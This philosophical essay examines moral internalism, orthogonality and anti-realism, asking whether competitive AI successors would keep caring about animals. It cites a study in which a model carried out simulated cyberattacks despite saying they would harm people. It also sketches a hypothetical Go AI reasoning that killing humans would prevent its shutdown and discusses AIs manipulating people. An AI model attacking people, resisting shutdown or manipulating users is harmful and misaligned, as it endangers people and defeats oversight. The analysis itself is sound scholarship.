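The standard test case is the amoralist, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Suppose Max agrees that cheating pensioners is wrong, can explain why as well as anyone, and cheats them without reluctance. Externalists accept that Max really does judge it to be wrong. Shafer-Landau argues that such people are possible because we can conceive of them, though people can also seem to conceive of impossible things, such as a largest prime number.

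Internalists usually reply that Max either doesn't understand moral words or doesn't mean them. R. M. Hare thought people sometimes use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

This reply works less well for depression. A depressed woman may believe that she ought to visit her sick father, blame herself for staying in bed, and feel no inclination to get up. She isn't lying, and she presumably hasn't forgotten what "ought" means. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes how objections based on depression, apathy and psychopathy have led most internalists to a conditional view. In Michael Smith's version, moral judgements have to motivate people who are practically rational. On this view, the woman can judge that she ought to go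 without being moved to, because her depression makes her less than fully rational.

The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that conditional internalism may be trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the view is only that people whose judgements motivate them are motivated by their judgements. People can also lose motivation without any obvious irrationality. The encyclopedia describes a woman who helps the sick and poor for 20 years, decides she has done enough, and loses her motivation while still thinking she ought to help. Some internalists say her judgement is still a moral one because it is connected to earlier judgements that did move her. Others look for the connection to motivation in her community.

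Roskies thinks people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, refute the stronger forms of internalism. Doctors call their condition "acquired sociopathy". These patients do well on intelligence and reasoning tests, and their moral judgements match other people's, but they often fail to act on those judgements. They also lack the usual sweat-induced change in skin conductance when they encounter something emotionally charged. Roskies takes this as evidence that their judgements don't motivate them.

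Critics answer that the patients may still be somewhat motivated, or may have lost their grasp of moral concepts. The skin test measures motivation only indirectly, since people can be motivated without sweating. Even a perfect test might not settle the matter, because if it showed that the patients had no motivation at all, an internalist could still say that their judgements were not moral ones. Lifelong psychopaths are even harder to interpret, because they may never have learned to make moral judgements in the usual way, whereas the patients presumably did so before their injuries.

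One way to compare the views is to consider a successor that says neglecting animals is wrong and understands the arguments but feels no motivation to help.

| View | When must a moral judgement come with motivation? | Could the successor be making a moral judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional internalism | Always | No |
| Conditional internalism | When the agent is practically rational or psychologically normal | Only if it is irrational or abnormal |
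| Deferred internalism | Either now or in connected judgements, such as the agent's earlier ones | Yes, if it used to care |
| Communal internalism | When beliefs of that kind motivate the agent's community | Yes, while enough others care |
| Externalism | Never | Yes |

Some of these answers become odd when a whole population changes. If the successors are normally unmoved by animals, it is unclear whether "psychologically normal" means normal for them or for humans. On the communal view, one successor's belief could stop being a moral belief merely because the other successors had lost interest in animals, even though that successor had not changed.

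### Wanting to do the right thing

Smith argues against externalism from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this easily, because they hold that a new moral judgement brings a new motivation. Externalists need to add some desire that makes Jones's motivation follow her judgement, and Smith thinks it would have to be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

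Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, because good people care directly about fairness and about the welfare of those they love. A father who looked after his children only because he wanted to do right, and had worked out that looking after them was right, would have what Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice".

David Copp replies that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about their children. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that the desire to be moral can produce new concerns that later no longer depend on it. For example, someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain might give up fishing because they want to be a decent person, and after a few years care about fish directly.

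These replies seem convincing. The desire to do right would be cold if it were someone's only motive, but a person without it may have no reason to follow a moral argument to an unwelcome conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat this desire as necessary for convergence in their essay for Forethought. It could matter a great deal to the successors, because if competition removes an agent's fondness for animals but leaves its desire to do what is right, a good argument might restore its concern for them.

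### Why competitors study morality

Selection can favour knowledge of other people's morality even if it doesn't favour moral concern. A successor that sells to humans has to predict which practices will lead to a boycott and which apology will end one. It also benefits from knowing which partners will keep a promise when cheating would benefit them. Hendrycks expects AI agents that understand human psychology to become capable of manipulating people, and thinks some may take on human traits to appeal to our compassion.

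Suppose an ordinary successor, which can't predict moral reactions and doesn't care about animals, leaves 100 descendants over some period. The ability to predict moral reactions brings in enough business for 6 more, but running it reduces the total by 1. Actually caring about animals reduces it by another 4. An agent with the knowledge but not the concern therefore leaves 105 descendants, and an agent with both leaves 101. Comparing only the agent that has both with the one that has neither could make having a conscience look advantageous. If the two knowledgeable types start out equally common, there will be nearly 50 unconcerned agents for each concerned one after 100 such periods.

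The result would be different if other agents could detect a lack of concern often enough that an agent without it would lose more than 4 descendants. Otherwise, the successful agents will be those that understand other agents' consciences but have no conscience themselves.

To succeed, a firm needs to know what its customers and partners believe about morality, and those beliefs may be false. A restaurant owner can follow a religion's dietary rules perfectly without thinking that God gave them. If customers are mistaken about morality, the most successful firm will be the one that learns what they mistakenly believe. It would gain nothing by discovering a moral truth that none of its customers or partners accepted.

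Internalists might say that selection can't produce moral knowledge without concern, because an agent with no concern isn't making real moral judgements. This changes only how we describe the agent, and doesn't make successors any more likely to care about what is right. Suppose an internalist and an externalist visit a successor's factory farm. The externalist says that the owner knows the farm is wrong and doesn't care, while the internalist says that the owner knows only what people call wrong. They still agree about how many animals are in the cages and how long they will stay there.

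A test of a current AI model offers a loose parallel. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often said, when asked separately, that a cyberattack would harm a real person. Yet in simulations it attacked just as often when its notes described the target as real.

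This is evidence that a model's answers to moral questions can be a poor guide to its conduct, but it doesn't show that the model knew the attack was wrong and didn't care. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, and in many of its attacks it didn't reason about harm at all. Saying that an action would harm someone is also different from judging it wrong. And a model's answer to a direct question may not be what guides it in the middle of a long task. For some of the other models tested, the gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the researchers worded the question.

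### A problem for hopeful realists

Optimists about the successors might want to combine moral realism with internalism, so that agents who found the moral truth would have to be moved by it. But internalism has long been part of an argument against realism, which Shafer-Landau sets out roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an action right is motivated to some extent to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate anyone nor produce anything that does.
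3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

If moral judgements are not beliefs, they can't be true beliefs about independent moral facts. The second step is often called the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. It draws support from a difference between beliefs and desires. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief, but if I want there to be milk, I have a reason to go to the shop.

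Realists avoid the conclusion in different ways. John McDowell rejects the second step because he thinks some beliefs can motivate by themselves. Externalists such as Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink reject the first step. Shafer-Landau rejects both because he thinks moral beliefs can motivate without a separate desire but don't always do so.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes that selection will make the successors moral. Selection had its best chance of tracking moral facts under naturalist realism, but Railton, Boyd and Brink are among that theory's leading defenders. On their view, successors might reliably recognise what is good for humans and care about it only when it affected profits. Railton suggests asking how we might change the way we live so that moral conduct would more often serve the ends people already have. For the successors, that could mean making cruelty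 unprofitable, but somebody would have to want to do this and have the power to do it.

### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A brilliant planner, for example, might want nothing except paperclips. The exceptions are awkward cases, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

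Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation. Even if some moral beliefs would motivate any agent that held them, an agent could perhaps be extremely good at making plans without ever forming those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis is often part of an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that this reasoning uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which exceeds human ability in nearly every area. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while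 the general has to keep asking which goals matter now, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. It realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. People who worry about AI can easily imagine the program having these thoughts, but they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep promises. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary, because an AI that could think broadly enough to threaten humanity could also think about whether its goals were worth having, as humans do.

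Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics, but asks why it would care. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, since that is the only standard it has, so it should nearly always keep its present goal.

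He allows for exceptions, but they don't involve moral insight. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the first AI adopted the new goal, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. The first AI would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström also disputes the comparison between the Go program's two kinds of thought. Greater intelligence makes agents less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "better for winning at Go", the claim that keeping promises is better is false when keeping them makes no difference to the game. If "better" means something else, such as causing less suffering, a superintelligence could accept the claim and still care only about Go.

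Müller and Cannon make a good case that a superintelligence would be able to question its goals. Humans do this, and sometimes change their lives as a result. But as they also say, people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. An agent with a single clear goal would have no such conflict, while a successor that valued profit, honesty and knowledge might have many, and its goals could change in unexpected ways. So Häggström's argument works best for agents with one fixed final goal. He admits that it is somewhat circular to assume such goals can be stable, since that is part of the dispute.

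Competition makes his conclusion more plausible because selection can make a rare type of agent common. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people start from the claim that an intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible and end up treating it as likely without justification. The logical point is fair, but suppose 99 percent of intelligent agents would give up pursuing growth if they thought about it long enough. The other 1 percent would leave more copies and might eventually make up nearly the whole population.

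### What it would take for intelligence to bring goodness

Häggström thinks moral truth would restrain any sufficiently intelligent AI only if moral realism is true, such agents can learn the moral truth, and knowing it compels them to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and two of its parts resemble items on Buhler's list of seven conditions for doing what is objectively best. The requirement that knowledge compel action is much stronger than ordinary internalism, which guarantees only some motivation.

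*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another post on the forum, argues against orthogonality from moral realism, and gives realism about 85 percent odds. But realism is only one of Häggström's three conditions. Someone who accepted that figure, and gave each of the other two conditions a 50 percent chance if the ones before it held, should give all three together about a 21 percent chance.

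Even if all three conditions held, humans might not like the result. Häggström discusses a possibility Bostrom raised, that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains are probably not very efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals and use the other galaxies to produce pleasure. But an AI compelled to maximise pleasure would have no obvious reason to accept it.

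### Avoiding moral knowledge

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that moral realism might not change behaviour, whether internalism or externalism is true. If externalism is true, everyone could learn the moral truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that they ought to give to charity but never does. If internalism is true, people may prefer not to learn things that would make them act against their own interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be why we dislike lectures about our duty to give.

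The successors would have the same incentive. Suppose one of them could pay for a thorough inquiry into whether chickens matter. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the inquiry would convince it that they do, and if convinced, it would want to spend 5 units a round on them. By its current values, the inquiry has an expected cost of 3 units a round, plus the researchers' fees. It can decline to pay for the inquiry without deceiving itself.

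Agents don't need to plan this avoidance. If moral discoveries put the agents who make them at a competitive disadvantage, selection favours agents with little curiosity about ethics. Such agents could still be curious about physics, their competitors' plans and the rest of the philosophy that Wei Dai thinks powerful civilisations need.

It might be hard to avoid ethics entirely, however. A successor with human customers has to understand why they object to cages, and understanding their reasons too well could persuade it that they are right. If internalism is true, it would then have some motivation to stop using cages. The safest policy for its profits would be to learn what customers believe about chickens without considering whether those beliefs are true.

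## Does anti-realism make every departure from present values a loss?

If moral anti-realism is true, the successors aren't missing an independent moral fact when they ignore animals. People who care about animals may still hope to prevent that future, and there is a tempting argument that they should hope to prevent any change in values at all:

1. There are no moral facts independent of attitudes.
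2. So people can judge a future only by somebody's attitudes.
3. The people judging are us, with the attitudes we have now.
4. Those attitudes rank highest a future that keeps them.
5. So every departure from present values is a loss.

The first step is anti-realism itself. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the next three.

### Whose attitudes?

Most anti-realists accept the second step, though Korsgaard would look for a standard in agency itself rather than in anyone's particular attitudes. The third step obscures our disagreements with one another. A Jain monk who avoids treading on insects and a cattle rancher have different values, and no future can satisfy both. If every departure from a person's values were a loss, the monk would have to count most of the present as a loss too.

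Our successors, judging by their own attitudes, may rank a world full of busy firms above ours. If anti-realism is true, nothing independent of attitudes makes our ranking more correct than theirs, but this gives us no reason to adopt theirs. For example, someone who hates cruelty doesn't have to start liking it when they learn that cruel people will one day outnumber kind ones.

The fourth step confuses judging a future by our attitudes with judging it by how many of its inhabitants share them. A woman who loves roses wants roses in the local park. She would be satisfied with a gardener who didn't care about roses but planted them because the contract required it. Still, a park will usually have more roses if its gardener likes them, and people who care about animals have a similar reason to want future agents to care about animals too. That reason is only as strong as the connection between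 what agents value and what happens to animals.

### What different anti-realists can say

On simple subjectivism, a change is a loss for me if I would prefer it not to happen, so whether the successors represent a loss depends on who is judging. Someone bored by art may welcome its end. A few people may want values never to change, and the fourth step is true for them, but a realist could have the same preference.

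Subjectivists who appeal to ideal reflection can say that present attitudes are mistaken. The blogger Holden Karnofsky, for example, writes in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what a future version of himself, who had learned and reflected more, would think of his present choices. He regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress and hopes to anticipate further progress.

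Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that later generations will condemn us as we condemn our ancestors, and that all of this is random change. Karnofsky calls one version of this objection "super-anti-realist", because it implies that there is nothing interesting to say about how to improve morality. But even this extreme view doesn't support the argument that anti-realism makes every departure from present values a loss. If each period has only its own arbitrary standards, later generations' values are worse by our standards but better by theirs, and no wider standard makes the change a loss overall.

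An idealised subjectivist doesn't have to approve of whatever people think later. Agents who became common because they were cheap to run may hold values their ancestors would never have reached by reflection.

Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some group. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes aliens, from a story by Yudkowsky, who eat their own children, even though the children can suffer. The aliens endorse this on reflection, and they use "good" to mean eating children. A relativist can say that the aliens are right by their standard and wrong by ours. If humans gradually adopted the alien standard, the change would be a loss by the old standard and a gain by the new one. It wouldn't follow that humans ought to leave the aliens alone, since that is another moral claim, and it is false by most human standards.

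For error theorists, no change is a moral loss or improvement. They can still love animals, dread a future in which many are caged, and work to prevent it, as long as they don't claim that morality requires them to.

### Could my deepest values be wrong?

Expressivists think that someone who calls a change in values a loss is expressing disapproval of it, so they can call a change an improvement if they approve of it. A person who disapproves of buying paintings while animals suffer could praise the successors for giving up art and condemn them for abandoning animals.

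Expressivists find it harder to explain people's doubts about their own values. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) gives the example of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong. This person can easily say that people who disagree are mistaken. But if the judgement expresses a desire-like state rather than describing the world, it is unclear what the person could mean by "I might be mistaken".

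The philosopher Simon Blackburn proposed an answer as part of his quasi-realism, which tries to show that expressivists are entitled to talk much as realists do. Someone may admire information, imagination, maturity and coherence, and know that people who lack them often form bad opinions. On Blackburn's account, when she wonders whether she is mistaken about meat, she is wondering whether she would change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

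Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, agrees that this answer explains many of our worries about moral error, but he thinks it fails for fundamental error. A fundamental error would survive every change the person would regard as an improvement. If being mistaken means having a view that would not survive such changes, I can't be fundamentally mistaken. But I can think that you are, because your view might survive every improvement you recognise and still conflict with mine. The account thus gives me an immunity to fundamental error that nobody else has. As Ridge notes in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Egan thinks quasi-realists have no other account of error, so he takes this failure to refute quasi-realism.

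In his reply, Blackburn says his proposal describes what people are doing when they think they might be mistaken, not what makes a judgement mistaken. If so, it doesn't guarantee that a view that survives every improvement is correct, which is the guarantee Egan objected to. But it also doesn't explain what I would be worrying about if I thought one of my views might survive every improvement and still be wrong. That worry seems to make sense, even if it is far-fetched.

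*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to weaken Egan's charge of smugness by arguing that smug people are usually unwilling to listen, while expressivists have good reason to listen because they don't know which of their values would survive improvement. Gamester suggests instead that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct. Neither side would then have more right than the other to call the opposing view mistaken.

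Suppose the ancestors' concern for animals would survive every improvement they recognise. If Egan is right, expressivist ancestors can call their successors' indifference a mistake but can't make sense of the thought that the successors might be right, so they would have to treat any departure from such a fundamental value as a loss. This is the closest expressivism comes to implying that all value drift is bad, and it applies only to values that would survive every improvement. On Gamester's view, the verdict would depend on whether the successors' outlook is reasonable, which is itself a normative question.

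### How anti-realism escapes Street's dilemma

Street's reason for preferring anti-realism makes it difficult to dismiss the successors' values on the grounds that competition produced them. Street thinks anti-realists can explain why our values match evaluative truths by reversing the order of explanation in the tracking account. On this view, selection and other causes first gave people a large set of attitudes, and evaluative truths depend on those attitudes.

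This lets anti-realists accept whatever scientists discover about where our values came from. Unlike realists, they don't have to classify each influence on our values as either helping us see the moral truth or distorting our view of it.

Street concludes that nothing was valuable before life began. Creatures then started to value things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. Once they had complicated systems of values, they could discover that something they did not yet value was already valuable, because their other attitudes supported it. For example, someone who believes in loyalty may realise that they owe a neglected friend a visit.

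The same account would apply to the successors. Competition gave them their starting attitudes, much as natural selection gave us many of ours. If such an origin doesn't prevent us from being right about our reasons for action, it doesn't prevent them from being right about theirs. An anti-realist can still oppose the successors because they hurt animals, but not simply because an indifferent process shaped their values.

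Carlsmith makes a related point about an AI that wants only paperclips. If moral truth lies outside nature and never affects it, then neither humans nor the AI have any reason to think that nature gave them the true values. An anti-realist finds it unsurprising that humans value what is good from a human point of view, but the AI could say the same about itself and paperclips.

### Present values that favour change

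Many people's present values favour some departures from those values. A mother who wants her daughter to think for herself may be pleased when the daughter rejects her mother's politics for good reasons. Someone who values variety may want distant civilisations to develop customs nobody has yet imagined, including some that person would find dull.

People also value tolerance. In a lecture on the future of AI, Carlsmith gives the example of a neighbour who spends his time in the garden on a hobby that others think is a waste. Most of us wouldn't take over the garden to put it to better use, though we would intervene if he tortured somebody there. Many people also care how values change. They accept rational debate but object to brainwashing, even if both lead to the same opinions.

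C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man* turns this objection against people who want to fix the values of the future. As Carlsmith explains in *On the abolition of man*, Lewis imagined a generation with the power to decide what all later generations would value. He compared teachers who pass on an objective morality to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and teachers who don't believe in one to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis thought this power over later generations would be tyranny unless both sides answered to an objective moral law. An anti-realist doesn't have to agree, but anyone who shares his dislike of tyranny already holds a value that counts against preserving present values by force.

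Concern for whoever exists can also favour change. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and then enjoys the sensation the injury causes. She finds it implausible that the sensation itself would still give the patient a reason to stop it. If she is right, someone who cares about the successors' welfare can't assume that constant work is bad for them just because it would make humans miserable.

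Suppose someone scores possible futures from 0 to 1 on three things they value now. They give welfare a weight of 0.6, people's freedom to direct their own lives 0.3, and present traditions 0.1.

| Future | Welfare | Self-direction | Present traditions | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values stay fixed | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Values drift and the traditions end | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
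| The same drift, but competition also cuts welfare | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

This person's present attitudes rank the second future above the first, even though the person values the traditions that the second lacks. So the fourth step of the argument is false for them. The third future is much worse than the second because of the fall in welfare, not the change in values.

Whether drift is a loss depends on the numbers. With self-direction at 0.9 and no traditions, drift becomes a loss if welfare falls below about 0.62. If welfare stays at 0.7, drift becomes a loss when traditions have a weight of more than about 0.14 and the other two weights shrink in proportion. A devout person might easily give traditions more weight than that.

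Agents who live in the third future may use different weights. If they give welfare a weight of 0.1, self-direction 0.9 and traditions 0, they will score their own future at 0.84 and the one with fixed values at 0.43. They would think that competition had turned out very well. If anti-realism is true, no score independent of everyone's attitudes shows which side is right. But the person choosing today can prefer the second future to the third without such a score.

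The person in the example could fairly easily accept the successors' loss of interest in art, especially if the successors enjoy other things. But the person would object to their neglect of animals, because he or she gives weight to the welfare of any being that can be well or badly off.

### Is value fragile?

The strongest case for worrying about drift doesn't claim that every change is a loss. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals and "metamorals" in reliable detail. By metamorals he seems to mean the standards people use to revise their morals. He thinks that losing just one important value could ruin everything, and gives three examples:

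- A mind has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it repeats a single wonderful experience until the end of time.
- A mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not their objects, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody.
- A mind values everything humans do except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys.

Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not dislike repetition. Trying new things is useful, but an efficient agent would explore only as much as it needed to. If it tried fifty restaurants and was confident that it had found the best one, it would eat there every night. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

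The weighted example assumes that a future can make up for losing one value by doing well on the others. If some values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, multiplying the scores would be more accurate. The future with fixed values would then score 0.7 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.28 and the future without traditions would score 0.7 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the drift that looked like an improvement would be a total loss. Yudkowsky doesn't think every value works this way. Traditions may well be replaceable, but a future in which nobody is conscious might have no value, however well it did in other respects.

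Yudkowsky says that a good future would be full of strange beings with pleasures and aims he could never understand, so he is not defending present customs. But he thinks a change can be an improvement rather than noise only by some criterion, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. If agents lose it, nothing will lead them back to it. This applies to the successors, because the process that copies them rewards profit whether or not humans would consider the result an improvement.

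The examples may exaggerate how easily value is lost. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky chose unusually specific changes. A picture of a face looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. So we need to know which values competition is likely to remove, as well as which ones would be disastrous to lose. Fragility also depends on what someone values. Carlsmith points out that people who think goodness is mostly the absence of suffering have less to fear from random outcomes, because a random arrangement of matter probably can't suffer.

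### Other people's values

Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument for fragility. Two slightly different sets of values may agree about most of the choices people face now. But a powerful agent can choose among far more possibilities, and the best future by one set of values may be almost worthless by the other. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track through the city, so it hardly matters which one a passenger takes, but later they separate and some run in opposite directions. Similarly, utilitarians and religious traditionalists both approve of giving to charity, but they would build very different universes.

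If this argument shows that AI with slightly different values is a threat, it seems to show that other humans are too. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, since so many details of an ethical view can vary. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would accept endless repetition or illusory experiences, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value.

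The argument also applies to a person's own values, which may change slightly when they read a book or fall in love. If even small differences in values are disastrous, each person could safely trust only their present self to rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks plenty of humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, but that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject or soften one of the assumptions behind it.

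One way to soften them is to suppose that humans would converge on reflection. Carlsmith considers this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet properly defended. Another way is to deny that anyone will optimise the universe so single-mindedly. People have never had identical values. They live together partly because courts, elections and the power of others stop any one person from taking everything, so perhaps we should fear any agent with unlimited power, whatever its values.

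A balance of power would not be enough by itself. If thousands of AI agents want staples, drawing pins and paperclips, they may keep one another in check and still leave humans with nothing. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule.

A commenter on the essay objects that if adding powerful agents who don't share our values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. A person today has a smaller share of the world's power than they would if there were only 800 million people, but is probably better off living among 8 billion. This is a good reason to reject the claim that every difference in values is a threat. The commenter accepts that the answer would change if the newcomers were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. It might also change if they no longer needed us, as may eventually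 happen with the successors.

People who fear AI drift because they think value is fragile need to show that the particular changes competition produces would remove something that matters a great deal to them. A shift toward indifference to suffering is a plausible example. It isn't enough that future values will differ from ours, because then they would also have to fear the values of their own grandchildren.

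### Losses that nobody notices

Moral realism allows a kind of loss that anti-realism doesn't. An anti-realist can say that the successors have lost something without noticing, because we disapprove of what they do, or because they would disapprove of it themselves if they thought harder. But on views that tie moral truth to attitudes, a change can be a loss only if it conflicts with some actual or idealised attitude. If realism is true, we and the successors could all reflect perfectly, approve of the change and still be wrong.

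Population ethics provides a possible example. Total utilitarians think a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves it. Forethought estimates that the United States would have more than a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. If total utilitarianism is true, the change in attitudes to family size may have been an enormous loss. But the people who were never born can't object, and hardly anyone alive thinks of the change that way.

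Carlsmith is sceptical of realism but takes the possibility seriously. He thinks that if there is a moral truth that every clear-sighted mind would recognise, it is overwhelmingly important that we don't give up looking for it in the mistaken belief that morality is subjective. A realist who doubts that all clear-sighted minds would recognise the truth has even more to worry about, because competition could remove the last agents able to see what had gone wrong. Those who remained might sincerely believe that things were better than ever.
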